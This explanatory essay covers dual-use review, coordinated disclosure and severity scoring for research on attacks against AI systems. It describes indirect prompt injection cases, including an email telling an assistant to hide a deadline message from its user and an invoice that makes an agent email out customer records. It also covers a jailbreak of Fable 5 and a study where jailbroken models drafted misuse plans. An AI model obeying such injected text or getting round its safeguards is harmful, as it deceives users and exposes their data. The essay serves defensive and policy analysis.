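# Dual-use review and disclosure windows for research on attacks against AI systems

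## What attack research on AI systems produces and why sharing it is disputed

Attack research on AI systems is the search for ways to make those systems act against their users or makers. Security companies, universities, AI developers and government institutes do this research, mostly so that weaknesses can be repaired before criminals use them. However, the detail needed to repair a weakness is often enough to exploit it. Researchers call such work dual-use, and *dual-use review* means deciding whether and in what form the work may go ahead and be shared, whoever makes the decision. Findings usually go through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the affected vendor privately and publishes after a repair or an agreed time. The time between the private report and publication is the *disclosure window*, also called an embargo.

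### Agents, injected instructions and jailbreaks

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read files, browse, send messages or run commands. An agent that goes wrong can do things with its user's access, not just produce bad text as a chatbot would. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, which exposes them to *prompt injection*, an attack in which a model obeys an attacker's text as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The attack is called *indirect prompt injection* when the text is in material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a code file. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this "agent hijacking".

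*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public attack contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check the inbox for anything urgent. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction for the assistant to mark a certain email about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the assistant complies and gives the user a normal-looking summary. The attacker needs no password or access to the mailbox beyond the ability to send it an email.

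In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why this attack can work. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The user's request and the stranger's email are both text in that sequence, and the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

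A *jailbreak* is a way for a model's own user to get past the vendor's safeguards and obtain output the model is meant to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the user is the victim and the attacker is a third party. Willison (2024), the developer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using his term for jailbreaks. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of attacks, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The distinction matters for disclosure because an attack that hijacks an agent has a particular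 victim and usually involves a product whose maker can change something about it.

### What a study leaves behind

Research on attacks against AI systems can produce a description of the weakness, working attack text, code that generates attacks, a dataset of successful attacks, and success rates. These outputs are not equally useful to attackers and defenders.

A description of a weakness on its own ("this assistant acts on instructions in incoming mail") may be enough for a defender to start redesigning the product. It shows a skilled attacker where to look but gives an unskilled one very little. If the weakness is already common knowledge, the description adds almost nothing for anybody. *ADVERSA* (2026), a jailbreak study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, relies on that argument. It names the general framings that worked, withholds the exact prompts, and reports that vendors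 received no notice before publication because the study identified no new technical vulnerability. That reason is reasonable for the framings but less convincing for the prompts, which the study withholds because they could help attackers, and which vendors could have used as test cases.

Attackers can copy working attack text directly. Defenders want it too, because rerunning the old attack is the most direct way to check a repair. The text becomes less useful to both sides over time. Dziemian and colleagues point out that fixed collections of attacks become outdated, and that newer attacks, adapted to specific defences, have beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

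Code that generates attacks stays useful longer than the attack text itself, because it can produce new text when the old text stops working. Authors openly disagree about whether to publish such code. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026), on attacks against agents, comes with public code so that others can verify the results and build stronger defences. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), on a form of prompt injection that waits for a trigger, offers its generator only on request, to vetted researchers doing defensive work. Such restricted access is called a *research-only release*.

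Access to attack datasets can depend on who requests it. The Gray Swan contest drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers published the test environment without the attack text, along with 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, but on no closed model. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on the downloadable ones, while CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received everything. Anyone else, including a small company that builds an agent on one of those closed models, can ask the organisers to run an evaluation on the full benchmark.

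Even success rates, which look like the harmless part of this research, can help an attacker pick a target. In the contest, they ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI argues that such comparisons also help users judge the risk of models they might adopt. Real attackers would usually face harder conditions, because contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their extra filters. Still, even a 0.5% rate is worrying for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

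*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry consortium's test of eight downloadable models, shows how far caution about publishing numbers can go. Across all the models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain harmful requests to 18.65% under jailbreaks. The consortium publishes an overall grade for each model but withholds each model's results for particular hazards because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error for them. For weapons of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models.

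Maple and colleagues also withhold their prompts, templates and code, partly to prevent misuse and partly because a developer could train a model on published test prompts and so raise its score without making it more robust. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, instead requires submitters to share their attack material openly so that outsiders can reproduce their claimed results. As a compromise, the consortium keeps the full evidence and shows it to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, but others still cannot check its results this way.

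### How disclosure came to work for software

Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* traces the argument over disclosing security flaws to an 1853 treatise on lock construction. The institutions for handling such flaws date from 1988. That year Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread through known flaws and weak passwords and infected several thousand machines. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then formed a Computer Emergency Response Team as a central contact for internet users' security concerns, according to APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*.

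That team, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated vulnerability reports ever since. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* reduces the process to two questions. The finder of a flaw keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to inform. Vendors and researchers have mostly settled on giving the vendor some time to fix a flaw before it is published more widely.

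Shared systems for identifying and rating flaws grew out of the practice of disclosing them. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which began in 1999 and is managed by the non-profit MITRE, gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people know they are discussing the same one. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) followed in the mid-2000s and rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Governments later made parts of disclosure practice compulsory. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device companies to have disclosure programmes, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers.

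The waiting time hardened, in places, into a fixed number. Cattell and colleagues call 90 days standard, and their example is an AI case. Researchers at Google found a way to draw training data out of ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and published once the 90 days were up. (Actual windows for AI findings vary a good deal.)

Disclosure windows work best when a flaw affects only one vendor's product, the vendor can reproduce it, and a patch can fix it. Weaknesses in AI models don't fit these conditions well.

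### Where a model differs from ordinary software

David C warns against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the visitor typed as data. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but each of these only makes an attack less likely to succeed. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. This is an expert judgement and not a proof, but if it is right, a disclosure window can close while the attack still works in some form. Downloadable models are even harder to fix, since nobody can centrally patch the copies that other people already hold.

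Results also vary from run to run. A conventional flaw is generally either present or absent, but according to Cattell and colleagues, models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. When the Gray Swan organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Repeated attempts help attackers. When US government evaluators tried each attack several times, average success rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, which summarises CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

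A bug report is hard to confirm when the attack works only some of the time. If an attack works one time in ten and the tries are independent, a vendor who tests it once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while an attacker who tries it ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success ($1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$). For the same reason, a single clean retest after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Since vendors often update hosted models without visibly changing the version, the finder may be unable to tell whether the attack stopped working because of a repair, an unrelated update or luck.

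Attack research also produces *transferable attacks*, which work on models other than the one they were developed on. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the contest models and two more. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Contestants could reuse a trick from one model on the next, which may inflate the transfer figures somewhat but is unlikely to explain the lopsided pattern. The pattern suggests that attacks that beat the best-defended model are the most dangerous to publish, which helps explain the decision to publish only Qwen attacks that had failed on every closed model.

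An attack that transfers between systems may have no single "affected vendor". Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting system, that companies do not pass reports on to one another by default, so a person who finds a flaw common to many systems has to report it to each company separately. Sometimes there is no obvious company to contact. CERT/CC once issued a notice that crafted inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, and then had to ask whom to notify. The inventors of gradient descent could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

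### Flaws in the software around the model

Many AI security findings have none of these peculiarities because they are ordinary bugs in the software that runs a model. Cattell and colleagues list CVE entries for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two toolkits for building models, and for LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other programs. Maintainers can fix these bugs, release a new version and tell users to update. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* adds that CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers for flaws reported through FLARE-AI.

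Real findings tend to mix weaknesses in the model with choices made by the system's designers. In the email example, the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instruction is a weakness of the model. The designers chose to let the assistant alter the mailbox while it reads strangers' mail, and they can reverse that choice in code. David C passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only the privileges that party would have. Under that rule, the fake email could no longer mark anything as read. It might still get the deadline left out of the summary, because writing the summary requires no special privilege, so a vendor can truthfully report a repair while part of the attack still works.

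*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) treats it as an open question whether model weaknesses should have their own rules. One view is that they should, because attacks exploit behaviour the model learned from data rather than code a programmer wrote. The other is that only outcomes matter, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. The outcome view fits hijacked agents fairly well, because stolen files and unwanted actions are familiar security harms. It is less useful for jailbreaks, where the harm may be only a paragraph of text, and vendors' policies on what they accept as a vulnerability vary accordingly.

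### Who gives clearance

In attack research, "clearance" loosely describes a decision shared among authors, ethics boards, conferences, vendors and sometimes governments, any of whom may see only part of the work. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* records its authors' own judgement that the defensive value of release outweighs the added risk. Maple and colleagues showed preliminary results and their disclosure plan to working-group members and outside experts, and had child-safety specialists review the most sensitive category. Several of the labs whose models were attacked in the Gray Swan contest helped design it or commented on the paper, as did the two government institutes.

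The United States has come closest to the language of permits in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, but states that nothing in the section on early access authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or publishing AI models. It also created a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which CyberScoop reported is called "Gold Eagle" and has begun to prioritise patches. Neither provision requires researchers to submit papers about attacking AI systems to anyone.

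## How the danger and benefit of an attack finding are weighed

Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious invoice can make a company's accounts assistant email customer records to a stranger. A researcher in this position typically chooses between telling only the assistant's maker, publishing a description of the weakness, and publishing the invoice itself. To weigh these options, a reviewer needs to know what each would add to what attackers already have, whether the attack works on other assistants, how much skill it takes to use, and how soon someone else would find it. The reviewer also needs to know whether defenders can repair the weakness or work around it, because if they can't, publication has little defensive value to set against the risk.

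If other people could easily find a flaw, the vendor should repair it quickly, because criminals may already know about it. But easy rediscovery also makes publication less harmful, since the flaw would not have stayed secret for long. A severity score that helps a vendor prioritize repairs may therefore mislead a researcher deciding what to publish.

### What publication gives to each side

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for these questions, comparing how much a piece of knowledge helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. The comparison covers only security. Publication can also advance science or hold companies to account, and these benefits may outweigh the harm to security.

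How much a publication helps attackers depends heavily on what they would have known without it. They might discover the weakness themselves or learn of it from each other. They must also understand the finding and turn it into an attack, which may take money and knowledge that the paper doesn't supply. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have made it themselves. A government hacking team may learn nothing from a paper it could have written, and a novice may be unable to follow the same paper. Ready-made attack code widens the zone because novices can run it without understanding it.

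Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument when deciding and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That seems right for setting norms, though it is hard to follow for someone who knows that a rival's paper is coming out next week.

The value of a publication to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on it, whether a good defence exists and how hard that defence is to spread. Publishing flaws in ordinary software tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws in locks can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its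 ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although people in his own field, computer security, routinely publish flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected openness to bring weaker security benefits in AI than in software, mainly because AI can imitate people. Its misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. In one example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and it would be hard to make them stop. Automatic detection is of limited help, since attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. The large technology companies that have to build many of the defences are also well placed to make the discoveries themselves, so they may learn little from publication. Shevlane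 and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their argument was qualitative, and they did not measure any of the factors.

### Prompt injection as a test of the claim

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mostly about attacks that use AI, whereas prompt injection is an attack on an AI system. Their main reason for pessimism was that defending against an attack can require changing how people trust each other. That reason applies only weakly to prompt injection, because stopping an assistant from emailing customer records requires no such change.

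Other parts of their framework still support them. One factor is whether the weakness is fundamental to the system, and David C thinks prompt injection is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how much work it takes to find the prompts that get through, which is what most defenders can hope to change.

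Attackers also adapt to defences, as Shevlane and Dafoe expected. Penligent's *Claude Jailbreak Risk Has Moved Beyond Chat* summarises NIST tests on a simulated agent running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack the testers developed for that setup succeeded 81% of the time. A detailed account of a defence can therefore also help attackers.

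Repairs to hosted models, on the other hand, spread more easily than most software patches. The vendor changes one service, and every user has the new version at once. (Downloadable models have no such advantage.)

Whether publication helps depends heavily on what the researcher found. In the invoice example, the vendor could require a person's approval before the assistant emails anyone outside the company. After that change, a public description would do little harm, and it would warn other developers who built their assistants the same way. The usual case for disclosing software flaws applies here almost unchanged. That case is much weaker for an attack text that works on many models, because vendors can only make such attacks less likely to work, and copying the text takes no skill. Shevlane and Dafoe's claim fits that kind of release well, but it would be too broad if applied to all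 research on prompt injection.

### Whether language models lower the skill barrier

In 2020, a paper without code or tools was hard for unskilled attackers to use. Language models may be weakening that protection by interpreting papers for them. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could turn well-meant research into plans for causing harm.

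Researchers picked 51 recent papers on language technology in five areas, choosing those whose methods, datasets or tools looked open to misuse. They then jailbroke three models (GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each paper, each model identified the parts that could be misused, posed a harmful research question and wrote a seven-stage proposal, from identifying the problem to setting out the real-world implications. GPT-4.1, for example, used a toolkit for measuring bias in language models to produce a plan for covert manipulation. Each model then graded all 153 proposals from 1 to 5 on harmfulness, feasibility of misuse and technical soundness.

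All three models produced proposals that Hashemi and colleagues consider harmful and technically plausible. The grades varied with the grader. GPT-4.1's average overall scores ranged from 4.39 to 4.48, depending on which model had written the proposals, while Grok-3's ranged from 3.96 to 4.09 and Gemini's from 3.54 to 3.79. In one case GPT-4.1 recorded a dataset as present when the proposal hadn't named one, an omission the other two models flagged. Hashemi and colleagues also suspect the models of favouring their own work, but the averages give this little support, since GPT-4.1 scored Gemini's proposals higher than its own.

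The study is weak evidence about real danger. The models only simulated carrying out the plans, so nobody knows whether any would work, and no human expert graded them. The papers were chosen for their potential for misuse, so harmful proposals in all five areas are unsurprising. The study also did not compare the plans with what a person could have planned from the same paper without a model, and a reviewer would need to know that difference. The study does give a good reason against leaving dual-use review to a language model, since the choice of grader alone changed the average score by most of a point. Hashemi and colleagues chose to publish their complete prompts, including the jailbreak, while acknowledging that malicious people could adopt the method.

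Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit for an ordinary software flaw from a public vulnerability report or from the patch, and gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation in its Fable 5 model. If models can build such exploits well, leaving the exploit code out of a report protects people less than it used to.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement over how much one jailbreak added to attackers' abilities took a leading AI model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers,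 which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government, and on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

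*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. By its account, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, and the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic answered that it knew only of a potential narrow jailbreak, supported by "verbal evidence". Officials had some reason to fear more than Amazon had demonstrated, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, separated by safeguards.

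Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

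Several outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the White House's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and said the company was not paying her. In remarks that Willison quotes, she argues that the prompts worked because they requested defensive work, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor and the government's response outsized, though it acknowledged very limited knowledge of the specifics.

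Penligent, a security company, fairly objects that a safeguard meant to block a class of behaviour failed in at least one tested case, even if other models could produce the same output. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's particular results gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique, which somebody might have tried on harder targets where Fable 5 outperforms other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing of that kind, but it was judging its own product with a great deal of money at stake.

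The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, much as one would expect from Moussouris's argument. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced Amazon's results. The new classifier therefore probably took little away from attackers, but it did restore the safeguard Anthropic had promised.

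Before the controls ended, CNAS blamed the lack of a standing process. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on models from across the industry before the government chooses a response. In this case, the comparison with other models came after the ban. If it had come first, officials would have known how ordinary the demonstrated results were, though some questions about the technique would have remained.

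### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

The episode showed that companies and officials had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks and has four axes.

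| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works across many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
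| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The technique is already public |

A reviewer first scores capability gain by comparing the jailbroken model with whatever attackers can already use. The top score is 4, for expert-level help with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who needs expertise to pick out the good answers has gained less. If the score is zero, the reviewer stops there and rates the finding CJS-0, or "informational", however easy or well known the jailbreak is.

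If there is some capability gain, the reviewer scores the other axes and adds the four numbers. The sum determines a provisional level: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

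Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in getting language models to comply. A jailbreak could take a specialist weeks to reproduce and still give that person help that even expert hackers would value.

Disclosure affects discoverability more directly than any other axis. A jailbreak scores 0 on this axis while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is published. The same jailbreak could therefore get different severity levels depending on whether a researcher has posted it online. That makes sense for a vendor deciding how quickly to respond, but someone deciding whether to publish would have to score the finding twice, as it stands now and as it would stand after publication.

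*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safeguards across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields an SQL injection example found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### How the same behaviour falls to zero

One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging component Log4j that let attackers run their own commands on affected machines. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic first imagines a jailbroken model that finds it that month, when by assumption no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large and the finding is severe. Anthropic then imagines someone jailbreaking a present-day model to find the same flaw. The model does essentially the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell,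 so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

The 2021 case also shows why reviewers may raise a level. The vulnerability affected a large part of the internet, but a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, which would lower the sum. Anthropic's rules allow a reviewer to raise the level for a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software, however limited the technique is.

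CVSS treats Log4Shell differently, and *Worked Examples* gives its score under version 3.1 as 10.0, the maximum. The score describes what an attacker can do to a machine that still has the flaw, so it doesn't fall when scanners can detect the flaw. That makes the 10.0 relevant to the owner of an unpatched server, but someone deciding whether to restrict a model because it can find Log4Shell should consider the zero instead.

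*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that today's advanced capability may become commonplace. Each time a stronger model becomes widely available, it joins the baseline of tools against which reviewers measure the next jailbreak. If capable models spread quickly, each new jailbreak could add little and receive a low rating while attackers as a whole became much more dangerous. Ratings made this way need a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, and they can't be added up to estimate total risk.

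The Forum has also released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The framework keeps close versions of Anthropic's four axes and grades each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the first two axes as measures of severity and the other two as measures of likelihood. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak can't earn a high rating just by being very easy. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, and that ordinary platform policies and cybersecurity ratings should deal with such cases. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

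With these scales, Anthropic and the government would have had a shared vocabulary in June, but they might still have disagreed. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding offered little or no capability gain, so it belongs at or near the bottom of that scale. An official who thought the technique could reach Mythos-level abilities would have placed it near the top. The disagreement would at least have been about capability gain, which the two sides could test.

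### An agent-hijacking flaw on the same axes

The result is stranger for the malicious invoice described at the beginning. The attacker sends the invoice, and the assistant reads it and emails customer records out of the company. Anyone can send an email with an attachment, and the attacker learns nothing about hacking and gets no expert help from the model. In Anthropic's terms, the capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the theft is rated "informational".

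A reviewer could try to avoid this by counting access to the records as a new capability for the attacker, but Anthropic defines the axis by how far the jailbreak advances a person's offensive abilities, and its examples concern finding flaws and writing exploits. The remaining axes would hardly reflect the customers' losses either. Ease of weaponization might be high, since the attacker only has to send an invoice, and discoverability would depend on whether the researcher had kept quiet.

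This is more a limit of scope than a mistake, because Anthropic designed the scale for users who misuse a model, and in a hijacking the user is the victim. The danger is that people will adopt it as a general scale for attacks on AI systems. Resilient Cyber similarly criticizes the four axes for leaving out which data a model can reach, which systems it can enter and what it can do there without approval. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Penligent would also assess the agent's access to data and its authority over tools.

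CVSS does much better with the invoice. In version 3.1, the analyst records how an attacker reaches the system and how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions can be trusted) and availability. Each answer has a fixed numerical value. Here the attack arrives over the network and needs no account, though an employee must ask the assistant to process the invoice. The loss of confidentiality is high. The damage to integrity is low, because the assistant sends a message that nobody authorised, and availability is unaffected. The impact part of the score is

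$$6.42\times\bigl(1-(1-0.56)(1-0.22)\bigr)\approx 4.22,$$

where 0.56 stands for the high loss of confidentiality and 0.22 for the low damage to integrity. The exploitability part is

$$8.22\times 0.85\times 0.77\times 0.85\times 0.62\approx 2.84,$$

where the last four factors stand for network access, low complexity, no account and the employee's involvement. The total is about 7.05, which CVSS rounds up to 7.1. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high.

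The 0.77 is difficult to justify because it applies to attacks that work reliably, and attacks on language models often succeed only some of the time. Under CVSS, an attack is complex when its success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and an analyst could reasonably count a model's randomness as one. The factor then becomes 0.44 and the total drops to 5.9, which is only medium. However, this unreliability may matter little to an attacker who can send the invoice twenty times.

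Version 4.0 of CVSS replaced the formula with a ranking based on expert opinion. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts compare their severity. Version 4.0 also grades harm to systems other than the one with the flaw. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* lists three levels of this harm, with the highest reserved for effects on human safety. Grading this harm separately suits agents, because the damage they do tends to occur in the mailboxes and databases connected to them.

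CVSS misses misuse by the model's user, which Anthropic's scale covers. When a jailbroken model helps a criminal write new malware, the model's own systems may suffer no damage, and the eventual victims have no connection to them. A reviewer therefore needs an uplift scale like Anthropic's for misuse by the user and a harm scale like CVSS for attacks on the user. Both will apply to some agent findings.

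Even a well-chosen score is a poor basis for a decision on its own. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity did no better than picking them at random. It also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision method called SSVC, which accounts for whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw and how exposed the affected system is. OWASP, the security non-profit, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that borrows from SSVC and focuses first on agents. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and would like the system to become the common standard.

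Other proposals add factors that Anthropic omits. CNAS would score "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak keeps working through long conversations and extended work by an agent. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. Anthropic's breadth axis counts targets and tasks, so an attack that works on ten companies' models scores no higher on that axis than one that works on a single model. The number of vendors may be the most important fact about the finding for a researcher deciding whom to warn.

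Who scores a finding can matter as much as which scale they use. Resilient Cyber doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer an independent body to maintain it. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that the labs listen to reports but contest their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and never guarantee that they will act. With a published scale, a researcher could at least make the lab state which axis it disputes.

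## Who reviews attack research before it is published

A paper on hijacking AI agents can become public before anyone outside the research team has judged whether publishing it is safe. University ethics boards often have no authority over such work, and conference committees see it only after the research is finished. By then the team may already have posted the paper as a preprint, a version released before peer review.

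### The authors' own decision

Authors in similar positions make different choices about what to publish. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected about 15,300 prompt injections from live websites and published the attack text because developers need it to test and fix their agents. It withheld the websites' addresses because naming the sites could bring their owners unwanted attention and damage their reputations. *ADVERSA*, the jailbreak study that gave vendors no notice, withheld its attack text and the descriptions of two of its test objectives. This difference is easier to defend because attackers could already find the first collection on the open web, whereas the exact *ADVERSA* prompts were the study's own.

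*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, justifies its release by arguing that the attacks need only an ordinary participant's abilities and reuse patterns already in the literature. The reuse of known patterns is a good reason to think that publication adds little. The low skill requirement would be worrying on its own, because a new attack that anyone can carry out is especially dangerous to publish.

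Authors sometimes remove risky details only after publishing them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study by a single researcher, examines nonexistent software packages that language models recommend to programmers. An attacker who registers one of these names can put malicious code where programmers will install it. The current version of the paper prints no name that an outsider could still register, but earlier versions included a top-ten table and a few examples, and those names remain public. An outside reviewer might have objected to the names before the first version appeared.

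### Why university boards often have no say

In the United States, government-funded research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects the people being studied. Many universities elsewhere have similar boards. But a researcher who loads their own copy of an accounts assistant with invented customer records and sends it a malicious invoice has no human subjects. The research puts customers of companies that use the product at risk, mainly through publication. *The Range Shrinks* gives the usual explanation for the lack of IRB review, that the study used no human subjects and so review "did not apply".

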